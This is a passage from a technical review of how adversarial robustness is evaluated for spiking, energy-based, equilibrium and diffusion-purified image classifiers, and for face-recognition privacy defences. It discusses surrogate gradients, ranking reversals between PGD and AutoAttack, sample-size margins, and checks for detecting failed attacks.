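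They also replaced APGD's update with their own optimiser, SA-PGD. For every colour value, it keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and divides the first average by the square root of the second. A colour value whose gradient keeps the same sign therefore moves further than one whose gradient keeps changing sign. SA-PGD caps each movement at the current step size, which it sets by APGD's schedule. A similar optimiser without the cap started faster than APGD but fell behind it in longer runs.

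The table shows the success rates, in per cent, of 100-step attacks on CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. HART, the best of the earlier special-purpose gradients in the table, combines firing rates with spike timing.

| Training | Training surrogate, APGD | HART, APGD | ASSG, APGD | ASSG, SA-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 75.38 | 77.22 | 84.06 | 88.44 |
| With weight regularisation | 70.81 | 73.15 | 81.49 | 86.44 |
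| With a penalty for dense gradients | 60.82 | 65.77 | 73.76 | 77.00 |
| TRADES | 66.27 | 70.63 | 75.91 | 79.56 |

If these rates count only images that the network first classified correctly, as is usual, the robust accuracy of the network in the first row fell from about 19% to 9%. The ranking of the four training methods did not change. On CIFAR-100, where the standard attack already succeeded more than 80% of the time, the new attack's success rate was five to six percentage points higher. SA-PGD made little difference when the surrogate was poor. With the training surrogate, it did slightly worse than APGD on three of the four CIFAR-10 networks and slightly better on the one with weight regularisation.

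An evaluator can get much of the improvement by searching for a good fixed sharpness, without adapting it. For the network in the first row, SA-PGD succeeded on 75.11% of images with the training surrogate, 84.04% with a single well-chosen arctangent for all neurons, and 88.44% with ASSG. The fixed arctangent therefore gave about two thirds of the gain.

Attack success also depends on the neuron type. A parallel spiking neuron has no reset and learns its own thresholds. On a CIFAR-10 network of such neurons, HART succeeded on 43% of images and the training surrogate on 79%, while ASSG with SA-PGD succeeded on 98.56%. HART's derivation assumes a conventional neuron, which probably explains its low success rate.

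The choice of surrogate gradient can reverse the apparent effect of depth on robustness. The supplement to *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* compares 19-layer and 43-layer versions of one architecture. With the training surrogate, SA-PGD's success rate fell from 75.11% on the shallower network to 71.76% on the deeper one, so depth seemed to help the defence. With ASSG, the rate rose from 88.44% to 91.43%. The gradient passes through more surrogates in a deeper network, so a poor surrogate weakens the attack more.

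Wang and colleagues conclude that earlier work significantly overestimated the robustness of spiking networks, and their evidence supports this. Their own robustness estimates are probably still too high. The loss under ASSG levelled off only after about 1,000 steps, ten times as many as in the main tables, and the success rate was still rising slowly. They compared ASSG with single surrogates but not with an ensemble, and included no gradient-free attack.

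The result for Poisson coding, which turns each pixel into random spikes, is the least certain. The best attack, HART with SA-PGD, succeeded on only 63.60% of CIFAR-10 images, slightly more than ASSG. These attacks used 50 steps and averaged ten random draws per step, and experience with diffusion purifiers suggests that may be too few.

RGA and a 2025 method that fits the surrogate's width to the spread of potentials in a batch both did worse in this comparison than the plain training surrogate, although their designers had reported the opposite. Wang and colleagues suggest that the earlier tests, which used ten PGD steps, favored methods that raise the loss quickly at first. The same short attacks are standard in adversarial training for spiking networks, so these networks have mostly learned to resist weak attacks.

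### Networks trained with random feedback

Some designers train networks without ordinary backpropagation because it is biologically implausible and poorly suited to low-power chips. In feedback alignment, the backward pass uses fixed random numbers in place of the network's weights. One related method sends error signals directly to each layer through random matrices, and another gives each layer its own local error. Networks can learn this way, but the signal that reaches the input is not the gradient of the loss. If the true weight on a connection is 2 and the random one is −0.5, an attacker using this signal gets the wrong sign for that connection.

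In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning*, Lin and Sengupta (2025) replaced the weights in the backward pass with random matrices, one layer at a time, and the single-step attack became weaker with each replacement. Accordingly, when each network was attacked through its own backward pass, those trained by the three local methods looked more robust than those trained by backpropagation.

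Lin and Sengupta's remedy is a substitute network that has the same structure and trained weights but uses ordinary backpropagation and surrogate gradients. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of hand gestures recorded by an event camera, adversarial examples made on the substitute fooled the locally trained networks more often than examples made with the networks' own feedback. Because the substitute has the same weights and makes the same predictions, this is a white-box attack with a better gradient, although Lin and Sengupta describe it as transferring examples between models.

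They also found that networks with explicit recurrent connections mostly resisted the corrected attack better than purely feedforward ones. That finding needs a stronger test, because their PGD attack took only three steps, each too large for the attack to refine its changes. Each step was 0.07, or about 18 colour levels, while the largest perturbation they allowed on CIFAR-10 was 16 levels.

### Energy-based networks

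In *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?*, Siddharth Mansingh and colleagues made the bolder claim that their networks are inherently robust, with no adversarial training and no loss of clean accuracy. These networks have connections running both ways between neighbouring layers. The image stays fixed while the layers influence one another until the state settles, and the final layer's state gives the prediction. Equilibrium propagation trains the network by nudging the output slightly towards the correct answer and slightly away from it, letting the state settle each time, and adjusting the weights according to the difference between the two settled states.

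The main summary is a mean over four attacks and all the strengths tested. The next table shows this mean alongside the results at a strength of 8/255, all in per cent. The Square Attack tests used 600 images from each dataset.

| Network | Mean, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | Square, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 | Square, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional | 43 | 5 | 13 | 7 | 12 |
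| Energy-based | 58 | 15 | 47 | 6 | 24 |
| Adversarially trained | 61 | 36 | 55 | 26 | 38 |

Averaged over attacks, the energy-based network is three points behind the adversarially trained one. Under AutoAttack, it is 21 points behind on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100, where it does no better than the undefended network. The average hides the worst case, and it includes changes as small as 1/255, under which even the undefended network is often still correct. It is also hard to reconstruct. The paper's 16 separate CIFAR-10 results average about 49% for the energy-based network and 53% for the adversarially trained one, so the published means may include tests missing from its tables.

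Some of the separate results look unreliable. The energy-based network scores 86, 63, 44 and 15 on CIFAR-10 both under AutoAttack with L-infinity limits and under PGD with L2 limits. Different attacks with different limits are very unlikely to give the same four scores, so one row is probably a copying error. The adversarially trained network has 74% clean accuracy but 78% under the mildest AutoAttack, which is impossible if both figures come from the same images.

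Mansingh and colleagues checked for gradient masking by attacking the state after different numbers of time steps. The attack became stronger as the network settled and stopped improving after about 60 time steps. They argue that masking would have produced the opposite trend, because gradients should fade as the state approaches equilibrium. This is evidence against one kind of masking, but the plateau shows only that the gradient has stopped changing, and it could still point in the wrong direction. PGD ran for only 20 iterations in these tests.

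The Square Attack result has a sampling error of about four points either way, too small to explain the energy-based network's 34-point lead over the ordinary network on CIFAR-10 under that attack. However, accuracy was much lower under AutoAttack on both datasets, and on CIFAR-100 the lead disappeared. The energy-based network may well be harder to fool with very small changes or by random search, but the paper's own figures at 8/255 contradict the claim that it is about as robust as an adversarially trained network.

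### Can sparse gradients mean real robustness?

In *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness*, Luu and Luu (2026) found that undefended spiking networks kept up to 40.55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under seven-step PGD at 8/255. The best published figure for a purpose-built defence in their comparison was 22.71%, though that network had much higher clean accuracy. Luu and Luu attribute the result to sparse gradients, in which many entries are zero, rather than to a fault in the attack.

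The argument has some force, because an attacker has little to gain from changing inputs that truly have no effect on the loss. But a gradient can also be zero because of how the program computes it. Max pooling, for example, passes on only the largest value in a small window, and the gradient goes back to that value alone. In a window of nine silent neurons, making any one of them fire would change the output, but standard software sends the gradient to just one.

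To test their explanation, Luu and Luu trained networks with average pooling, which spreads the gradient over the whole window. For the network with the best result, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.55% to 33.29%, while clean accuracy rose from 73.34% to 75.28%. They interpret this as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but average pooling changes both the network and the gradient available to the attacker, so the drop could come from a weaker defence or a stronger attack. They also checked that gradient size was stable, but the denoising front ends described earlier had misleading gradients even though they were finite. Luu and Luu acknowledge that obfuscated gradients may have influenced their results and call for stronger attacks on such networks.

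A cleaner experiment would keep the max-pooling network's weights and use average pooling only in the backward pass. If accuracy under attack fell, the zero gradients had been keeping the attack from finding adversarial examples. An evaluator could also change the pixels with zero gradients by the full 8/255 and measure the loss. If the loss really doesn't depend on those pixels, even the worst combination of such changes should have little effect.

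The best evidence for real robustness comes from the networks that Wang and colleagues attacked. APGD with the training surrogate succeeded 14.6 percentage points less often on the network trained with a penalty on dense gradients than on the one with plain adversarial training. With ASSG and SA-PGD, the gap was still 11.4 points. Better gradients thus removed only about a fifth of the apparent benefit, although the rest has not been tested with a gradient-free attack.

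## When do PGD and AutoAttack rank defences differently?

PGD and AutoAttack can rank two defences differently when one attack misses far more adversarial examples on one defence than on the other. In one published comparison, an ordinary network appears more robust than a deep equilibrium model (DEQ) under ten-step PGD, but less robust under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is usually the stronger attack, but PGD has been stronger on DEQs and diffusion purifiers, so an evaluator can't assume that AutoAttack's ranking is correct.

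### How the order flips

Measured robust accuracy is the true figure plus the attack's shortfall, the share of test images that are vulnerable but survive. For two models A and B, therefore,

measured gap = true gap + (shortfall on A − shortfall on B)

If A is really more robust, the attack will still put B ahead when its shortfall on B exceeds its shortfall on A by more than the true gap. Here is an invented example, in per cent:

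| | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| True robust accuracy | 50 | 47 | A |
| Under attack 1 | 55 | 52 | A |
| Under attack 2 | 51 | 55 | B |
| Lower of the two | 51 | 52 | B |

Attack 1 is weak, but equally weak on both models, so it correctly ranks A above B. Attack 2 works well on A and badly on B, so it ranks B above A. B still ranks first when we take each model's lower score, which is the best available estimate. Adding attacks can only improve each model's estimate, but it can make the comparison worse if one estimate improves much more than the other.

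### DEQs against ordinary networks

Yang and colleagues compared two DEQs with two ordinary networks of similar size on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all adversarially trained. The table gives accuracy in per cent. WRN-34-10 is a wide residual network with 34 layers, and PGD-10 is PGD with ten steps.

| Model | Parameters | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 million | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 | 48.51 |
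| DEQ-Large | 10 million | 79.67 | 47.12 | 48.37 | 47.12 |
| WRN-34-10 | 48 million | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 | 52.19 |
| DEQ-XL | 48 million | 81.17 | 51.70 | 54.09 | 51.70 |

Switching from PGD-10 to AutoAttack changes the gap by more than six points in both pairs of models, but reverses the ranking only in the larger pair. There, WRN-34-10 leads DEQ-XL by 4.90 points under PGD-10, while DEQ-XL leads by 1.90 under AutoAttack. If each model is judged by the lower of its two scores, WRN-34-10 leads by 0.49. In the smaller pair, ResNet-18 leads under both attacks, but its lead shrinks from 6.46 points under PGD-10 to 0.14 under AutoAttack. It leads by 1.39 points on the lower scores.

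Yang and colleagues conclude that the DEQs are competitive with the ordinary networks or even slightly more robust. Only the AutoAttack result for the larger pair supports "more robust". They state that a defence's robustness is its lowest score under any attack, and by that rule the ordinary network is more robust in both pairs.

Ten steps of PGD surprisingly beat AutoAttack, which can take up to 1,900 gradient steps on an image. Yang and colleagues attribute this to AutoAttack overfitting to the gradient it is given. They computed gradients in six ways, from the DEQ's final state, an intermediate state or an average over states, and tested each on classifiers that use different states. When the gradient comes from a state the classifier doesn't use, following it more thoroughly may produce images that disrupt the classifier's actual input less. They add that the intermediate gradients are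 only approximations.

Their results for DEQ-Large fit this explanation fairly well:

| State read by the classifier | Source of the unrolled gradient | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final | Final state | 42.67 | 37.27 |
| Early exit | Best intermediate state | 29.38 | 25.41 |
| Early exit | Average over states | 34.20 | 49.74 |
| Average of all states | Average over states | 47.12 | 48.37 |

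Across the two deep equilibrium models (DEQs), PGD-10 reduced accuracy more than AutoAttack in 30 of the 36 combinations of gradient and classifier. AutoAttack was four to five points stronger with the gradient best suited to the classifier, but more than 15 points weaker with averaged gradients against the early-exit classifier.

Overfitting to a gradient can't fully explain these results, however, because AutoAttack normally includes Square Attack, which uses no gradients. In the paper's appendix, Square Attack alone reduced the accuracy of DEQ-Large's final state to 45.34%. A normal AutoAttack run on that state should therefore leave accuracy at about 45% or lower, whichever gradient the other three attacks use. But five of the six AutoAttack figures for the final state are higher, from 49.66% to 65.53%. The paper doesn't explain how Square Attack ran inside AutoAttack, but these figures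 suggest that it was missing or attacked something other than the final output.

The AutoAttack column may therefore compare two different attacks. Yang and colleagues copied the scores for the ordinary networks from *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2021) but measured the DEQ scores themselves. Either way, DEQ-XL's 54.09% is at least 2.39 points too high, since PGD-10 lowered its accuracy to 51.70% with the same gradient.

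The near-tie also depends on the DEQs using the ensemble defence, which averages all the solver's states. When they used only the final state, as is usual, AutoAttack left DEQ-XL with 43.97% accuracy, about eight points behind WRN-34-10, and DEQ-Large with 37.27%, about 11 points behind ResNet-18. Because none of the attacks used the ensemble's own gradient, they probably overestimate robustness more for the DEQs than for the other networks, and WRN-34-10's real lead is probably more than 0.49 points.

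### PGD with EOT against AutoAttack

The results for diffusion purifiers were similarly surprising. Lee and Kim ran both attacks on DiffPure and on ADP, an earlier purifier that cleans an image in at most eight steps. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

| Defence | Limit | PGD with EOT | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | L-infinity, 8/255 | 46.84 | 63.60 |
| ADP | L-infinity, 8/255 | 33.48 | 59.53 |
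| DiffPure | L2, 0.5 | 79.45 | 81.70 |
| ADP | L2, 0.5 | 73.32 | 79.57 |

Both attacks rank DiffPure above ADP, but at 8/255 the gap is 13 points under PGD and four under AutoAttack. In the original AutoAttack results, DiffPure was also more robust than comparable adversarially trained networks. Using PGD and better gradients, Lee and Kim instead found the purifiers less robust than adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, their own improved purifier was more robust than adversarially trained networks, but they used only 20 PGD steps there instead of 200.

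These tests used the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, which contains only APGD with EOT. Lee and Kim were therefore comparing two forms of PGD. They gave PGD 200 steps of a fixed size and AutoAttack 100 steps, with 20 noise draws per step for both.

By 2025 AutoAttack had become about as effective as PGD against DiffPure. Kassis and colleagues used it with corrected gradients, averaged over 128 draws, to reduce DiffPure's robust accuracy to 48.05% in only ten steps. They quote 48.28% for Lee and Kim's PGD attack, a difference of less than one image in their sample of 256. Better gradients lowered AutoAttack's estimate by about 15 points but PGD's by only about one.

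Which attack is stronger therefore depends on the quality of the gradients, and AutoAttack can be weaker than PGD even with exact gradients if they are noisy. ADP is short enough for ordinary backpropagation, so Lee and Kim attacked it with exact gradients, and AutoAttack still trailed PGD by 26 points. They also tested purifiers with only five denoising steps, using the same five steps in the attack and the defence. PGD was generally stronger against these purifiers too, and its lead grew as the defence added more noise.

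APGD's rule for halving its step size and returning to the best point so far may be the reason. With a random defence, a good step can appear to lower the loss, and the "best" point may look best only because of a lucky draw. If APGD halved the step size at every checkpoint, the step size would shrink from 16/255 to 1/255 by iteration 70. PGD in Lee and Kim's tests used steps of about 1.8/255 throughout. Averaging over 128 draws should reduce this problem, although no experiment has changed only the number of draws.

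PGD also becomes weaker when the gradients are poor enough. Lee and Kim computed gradients for DiffPure through shortened versions of its 100-step denoising process. Accuracy under PGD was 46.84% with 20 steps, 50.12% with ten and 62.93% with four. Coarse gradients weakened PGD much less on a noise-free version of the purifier, where accuracy was 36.41% with four steps and 35.96% with exact gradients. An evaluator who used four steps for both would conclude that noise adds about 27 points of robustness. With the best gradients Lee and Kim had for each defence, the difference was about 11 points.

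### Training, loss scale and budget

A model can learn to resist the attack later used to test it. Yang and colleagues trained their DEQs on ten-step PGD examples, then kept the saved version that scored highest under ten-step PGD on separate images. This selection favours robust versions, but also versions whose gradients mislead PGD. For the DEQ whose solver failed to converge, it probably favoured versions with masked gradients. A PGD score for a model trained this way may be less accurate than the same score for a model trained another way.

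The scale of a model's scores can reverse a ranking without any difference in training. In Croce and Hein's tests, the neural level sets network was 35 points ahead of Madry's adversarially trained network under APGD with cross-entropy loss, whose gradient had vanished. It was almost four points behind under the full AutoAttack suite.

Unequal budgets have a similar effect. When Lee and Kim compared purifiers with adversarially trained networks, they ran PGD for 200 steps on the purifiers and 20 on the adversarially trained networks. This probably made little difference, because the loss on adversarially trained networks usually levels off after a few steps, but any bias is against the purifiers. Equal budgets can also be unfair, because ten PGD steps may come close to the best result on one model and achieve almost nothing on another. It is better to run each attack until the result stops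 improving.

Attacking a purifier can take too long. Lee and Kim estimate that one experiment on a purifier with 30 network calls takes almost ten days on one data-centre graphics processor. The attack computes 200 × 20 = 4,000 gradients for each image. Run times like these are why researchers often test purifiers on a few hundred images, which adds sampling error to the other problems.

### How many images does a ranking need?

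If a share p of n randomly chosen images survives an attack, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √( p(1 − p)/n )

When robust accuracy is near 50%, its 95% margin of error is 6.1 points with 256 test images, 4.3 points with 512 and 1.0 point with 10,000. This margin accounts only for the choice of test images, not for adversarial examples the attack fails to find, so a larger sample can give a more precise estimate that is still much too high.

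Published "plus or minus" figures often leave out the uncertainty from the choice of test images. Lee and Kim report 46.84 ± 1.44 for DiffPure, but the 1.44 is the standard deviation over five runs on the same 512 images, so it reflects only the randomness of the attack and the defence. A different set of 512 images could easily shift the result by three or four points.

WRN-34-10 leads DEQ-XL by 0.49 points, which is 49 images in CIFAR-10's test set of 10,000. If each model were tested on a separate random sample of that size, the margin of error on their difference would be 1.4 points, nearly three times the lead. Reducing it to 0.49 points would take about 80,000 images per model.

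Testing both models on the same images is more efficient, because images that both classify correctly, or that both get wrong, cancel out. Let b be the number of images on which only the first model survives the attack, and c the number on which only the second does. The first model leads by b − c images, and the 95% margin on that lead is about 1.96 × √(b + c). (This is the basis of McNemar's test.) A lead of 49 images exceeds the margin only if

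b + c < (49/1.96)² = 625

The models would thus have to disagree on fewer than 6.25% of the images. Two networks with such different designs could well disagree on more. If they disagreed on 15%, the margin would be about 76 images, and a lead of 0.49 points would need about 24,000 images to be statistically significant, more than twice as many as CIFAR-10's test set contains. The published averages don't include b and c, so this test requires the results for each image.

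The same calculation applies to small samples. Kassis and colleagues attacked DiffPure with AutoAttack and scored it by a majority vote of ten purifications. Accuracy was 43.75% under approximate gradients from a shortened purifier and 39.45% under exact gradients, a difference of 11 images out of 256. They say this unequivocally proves the advantage of exact gradients. If both tests used the same images, the difference would exceed the margin of error only if the two attacks gave different outcomes on 31 images or fewer. Exact gradients are probably better, given the other evidence, but this result alone doesn't prove it.

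Retraining an architecture from a different random initialization slightly changes its robust accuracy. A claim that one architecture is better than another by half a percentage point therefore requires several trained copies of each, even if the test set is very large.

### A ranking reversal in privacy research

Failed attacks can distort comparisons in other fields too. In a model inversion attack, an attacker tries to reconstruct recognisable faces from a face-recognition model's training data. The attacker uses an image generator and follows the model's gradients towards a face that the model assigns to a chosen person. Researchers measure leakage as the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier identifies as that person, so a weak attack reveals little leakage and makes the model look private.

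Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, made two simple changes to a standard attack. They raised its learning rate tenfold and replaced its loss with either ordinary cross-entropy or a version that gives the target person a weight of about 1.05 and everyone else a slightly negative weight. As the model becomes confident, the ordinary cross-entropy gradient vanishes, but the modified version's gradient for the target's score approaches −0.05, so the attack can keep improving the reconstructed face.

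The table shows leakage in per cent from one network design trained on two collections of celebrity photographs. "Strongest" is the highest of the figures for the standard attack and the two adapted ones.

| Defence | FaceScrub, standard | FaceScrub, strongest | CelebA, standard | CelebA, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegLS | 10.5 | 69.2 | 34.0 | 35.9 |
| TL-DMI | 15.1 | 45.9 | 28.1 | 51.3 |
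| Trap-MID | 40.1 | 87.3 | 9.2 | 30.2 |
| None | 82.3 | 96.9 | 45.9 | 69.5 |

The defence NegLS makes the model overconfident, which weakens the gradients that the standard attack uses. Another defence, TL-DMI, takes a model trained on public images and retrains only its later layers on the private ones. On FaceScrub, NegLS seems more private than TL-DMI under the standard attack but leaks far more than TL-DMI under the strongest attack. On CelebA, TL-DMI seems more private under the standard attack, but NegLS is more private under the strongest. NegLS's designers missed its weakness because they had tried a higher learning rate and the cross-entropy loss separately but not together.

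The ranking can also change with the classifier used to score the reconstructions. Smith and colleagues used an adversarially trained classifier to rescore the same FaceScrub images from the standard attack. Measured leakage fell from 82.3% to 46.3% for the undefended model but rose from 43.0% to 90.1% for a strongly adversarially trained model. Neither classifier is a perfect substitute for a human judge, so the attack alone doesn't determine which model leaks more.

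These corrections changed a broader conclusion about robustness and privacy. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* found that models more robust to adversarial examples leaked more of their training data, but it limited the claim to three defences and excluded those that interfere with gradients. Smith and colleagues fitted the relationship to 16 models (undefended ones and those with the three original defences) and used it to predict leakage from 32 others. The fit, where 1 is perfect, was 0.598 with the standard attack, 0.655 with the adapted attacks, and 0.740 when they also used the adversarially trained classifier. They conclude that the relationship also holds for the defences that had seemed to be exceptions.

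The individual reversals are better supported than this general relationship. Changing only the classifier raised the fit to 0.701, a larger gain than from changing only the attack. Smith and colleagues also measured each model's robustness with AutoAttack alone. If a privacy defence masks gradients, its robustness score may be too high as well, which would distort the relationship too.

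## How can an evaluator tell that an attack has failed?

An evaluator can often tell that an attack has failed even without a better attack, because some results are impossible or very unlikely when an attack works. The evaluator can also compare the gradient with measured changes in the loss, monitor the attack as it runs, or plant an adversarial example and see whether the attack finds it.

### Warning signs

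Carlini and colleagues included most of the common warning signs in a checklist for evaluators. The signs are based on the same principle, that more time, more information or a larger perturbation limit can't make an ideal attack less successful, because the attacker could always ignore the extra help.

Accuracy under attack should never exceed clean accuracy, because the attack is allowed to leave an image unchanged. When it does, the attack has corrected some of the model's mistakes, as with the DEQ whose solver had not converged. Misleading gradients or a simple bug can cause this. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann et al., 2022) describes an attack that moved each image away from the class the model predicted instead of the correct class, so it sometimes corrected predictions that were already wrong. Overall accuracy can hide this bug if the attack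 causes more mistakes than it corrects, so the evaluator should look for individual images that the model got wrong before the attack and right afterwards.

A gradient-free attack should rarely succeed where a white-box attack fails, because the white-box attacker has the same information plus the gradients. Carlini and colleagues consider such successes strong evidence of gradient masking, and they advise checking whether the affected images have something in common. Adversarial examples transferred from another model should also succeed less often than a direct attack. The best source for them is a model similar to the defended one, such as the same network without the layers added by the defense. Carlini and colleagues also suggest trying at least 10,000 random changes per image. If any of them fools the model where PGD failed, PGD can be improved.

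A gradient-free attack's failure is less informative. Attacks that rely on the model's scores often do badly on randomised models, and a defence can stop them by hiding small differences in the scores. Hiding these differences does not stop attacks that use only the predicted class, but those attacks need many more queries.

An attack with many steps should succeed more often than an attack with one. If it doesn't, the evaluator can plot the loss on a single image after each step. The loss should mostly rise, and a smaller step size may help when it doesn't. Doubling the number of steps should make almost no difference to the final result. According to Carlini and colleagues, white-box attacks with a perturbation limit of 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, although some cases have needed a million.

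Raising the perturbation limit should never raise accuracy, since every change allowed under the smaller limit is still allowed. With no limit, accuracy should fall to zero, because the attacker can replace the image with one from another class. If the model still classifies some images correctly, the attack is faulty. But an attack that reduces accuracy to zero may still miss small changes that would fool the model.

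If an attack's results vary with the random seed, a single run misses some adversarial examples. Two runs can also give the same accuracy but break different images, so the evaluator should compare them image by image. The k-winners-take-all network's robust accuracy on RobustBench dropped sharply because Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend running the attack with the defence switched off. For a randomised defence, this means using the same random draw every time. If the attack still fails, the randomness can't be the reason, and the attack is probably faulty.

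### Checking the gradient

To test a gradient directly, the evaluator changes the image slightly and measures how the loss responds. For a random direction u and a small step h, the measured slope is

slope ≈ ( L(x + hu) − L(x − hu) ) / 2h

The slope measured along a random direction u should match the slope computed from the program's gradient, which is the sum of the gradient's entries, each multiplied by the matching entry of u. *Gradcheck mechanics* (2026), a guide from the machine-learning library PyTorch, describes both this fast check and a full check of every input value. For a CIFAR-10 image, the full check takes 6,144 runs of the model, while checking one random direction takes two.

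PyTorch's *torch.autograd.gradcheck* uses a step of h = 0.000001 by default and accepts a relative error of 0.1%, plus a small absolute allowance. In single precision, rounding error can hide the effect of such a small step, so the evaluator should use double precision or a larger step.

The equilibrium model from the earlier scalar example shows how the check works. Its layer is z → −1.5z + x, and its solver starts at zero and stops after two steps. Let the loss equal the final state, and let x = 1:

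- The implicit formula gives a gradient of +0.4.
- With h = 0.001, the final state is −0.5005 at x = 1.001 and −0.4995 at x = 0.999, so the measured slope is −0.5.

The signs disagree, so the gradient is wrong. Part of the reason is that the solver has not reached an equilibrium, where applying the layer once more would leave the state unchanged. Here it moves the state from −0.5 to 1.75, a residual of 2.25.

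For a neural ODE, the evaluator can repeat the forward and backward solves with a tighter tolerance. If the signs of large gradient entries change, the original tolerance was too loose for the attack.

With thousands of inputs, a single random direction may hardly involve the faulty entries, so the evaluator should try many. It also helps to measure the slope along the step that PGD is about to take. In the earlier four-input example, when only the first sign is wrong, the loss should rise by 7 per unit of step size based on the received gradient, but the measured slope is −1.

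A gradient can pass these checks and still be useless if the model isn't smooth. Suppose a defence rounds a colour value of 0.68 to 0.6, the nearest multiple of 0.2. The computed derivative and the slope measured over a tiny step are both zero, so they agree. But adding 8/255 raises the value to about 0.71, which the defence rounds to 0.8. The rapidly oscillating front end described earlier has the same problem, because its derivatives match the slope over a tiny step but have the wrong sign for a whole PGD step. The evaluator should repeat the measurement with steps as long as the attack's.

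A very small step can also make a correct gradient fail the finite-difference check. If an adaptive solver's output jumps by 0.001 between the two measured points, a step of 0.000001 adds 500 to the measured slope. BPDA and the surrogate gradients for spiking networks fail the check because they deliberately replace the true derivative. To judge whether such a gradient is useful, the evaluator has to measure whether the attack's steps raise the loss.

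### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned several of these ideas into automatic alarms, each with a suggested remedy.

| What the indicator measures | When it raises an alarm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | The gradient is zero or the program can't compute it | BPDA |
| Loss at 100 random points very close to the image | The loss differs by 10% or more on average | EOT, or averaging over small random changes to the image |
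| Success at each step | The final image fails, but an earlier one fooled the model | Return the best image found |
| Progress in the last ten steps | They account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or a different step size |
| Transfer from a stand-in model | The image fools the stand-in but not the real defence | A stand-in and loss that cover the whole defence |
| Attack with no perturbation limit | The attack fails | A different loss |

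The alarm for a lost success detects a common bug. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD implementations in the four most popular Python attack libraries returned the last image, even when only an earlier one had fooled the model.

Before running the full attack, the evaluator checks the gradient and the stability of the loss on ten images, since a fault in either could make the run useless. After the attack, the evaluator checks the next three indicators in the table and repeats the attack on the affected images. If the attack still fails, the evaluator tries an unbounded attack on a small sample.

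The team tested the method on seven defences, with 100 images each. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent under the original attack, two versions of APGD, and an attack with the suggested remedies.

| Defence | Main problem with the original attack | Original | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Vanishing gradients | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
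| k-winners-take-all | Unstable loss | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 |
| Input transformations | Unstable loss | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Ensemble diversity | Only ten steps | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Tiny gradients, unfinished search | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
| JPEG compression | Attack left out the compression | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 |
| Deep neural rejection | Unfinished search | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 |

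Most of these falls are far too large to be due to the small sample. For four of the seven defences, the better version of APGD did about as well as the corrected attack, so an evaluator who tried both versions would have found the weakness without the indicators. The remedies made the most difference for JPEG compression, where both versions of APGD had attacked the network without its compression step. None of the indicators was triggered by two evaluations that the team considered sound, one of an ordinary network and one of an adversarially trained network.

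The alarm for an unlimited attack is harder to interpret, because it shows that the attack can miss adversarial examples but not that it missed any within the perturbation limit. It went off for all six of the more recent robust models that the team tested, and they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. For five of these models, however, the attack failed on only two to five of the ten images sampled. An attack with no limit can get stuck far from the original image, in a region that an attack at 8/255 never enters. Later attacks have also hardly lowered AutoAttack's figures for most models on RobustBench.

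Most of the indicators could miss a gradient that is consistently wrong. In a DEQ, a misleading implicit gradient isn't zero, the loss may be stable, and PGD can settle at the wrong corner of the permitted region. The unlimited attack is the most likely of the six indicators to expose this fault.

### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann and colleagues test an attack on a modified model that they know to be vulnerable. For each test image, they take these steps:

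1. Generate random versions of the image, some well inside the perturbation limit and some exactly at it.
2. Run these versions through every layer of the defended model except the last.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for the original image and the inner versions and the other for the versions at the limit.
4. Check that the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, and skip the image if it doesn't.
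5. Run the original attack on the modified model.

Every version at the limit is now an adversarial example, so a good attack should find at least one. The attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. Zimmermann and colleagues also try about as many random changes as the attack had steps. If the random changes succeed nearly as often as the attack, the test is too easy to be informative.

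The original attacks on 11 of 13 published defences failed the test. Stronger attacks had broken or would later break all 13 defences. One of the failed attacks found a planted example only 4% of the time. Its code had let the model's normalisation layers keep changing during the attack. Fixing this and raising the number of steps from 20 to 75 gave the attack a perfect score on the test and reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

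Some defences include a detector that rejects suspicious images. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass the ordinary test, so Zimmermann and colleagues added an inverted test, in which the attack must find an image that the detector rejects. On one such defence, the original attack scored 26% on the ordinary test and 63% on the inverted one. A new attack that targeted both the classifier and the detector scored 99% and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

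The test missed two faulty evaluations. One had the bug described earlier, in which the attack moved images away from the predicted class. The modified model classifies every original image correctly, so the predicted and correct classes match and the bug has no effect. In the other evaluation, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the team couldn't make the test harder.

An attack can also fail the test and still break the real defence, as four of the 13 improved attacks did. The planted examples may be harder to find than the real ones, or the attack may be good enough to reveal a weakness without being the best available. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a very hard test and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. If no setting allows this while random guessing still succeeds much less often, there is reason to doubt the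 attack's robustness estimate.

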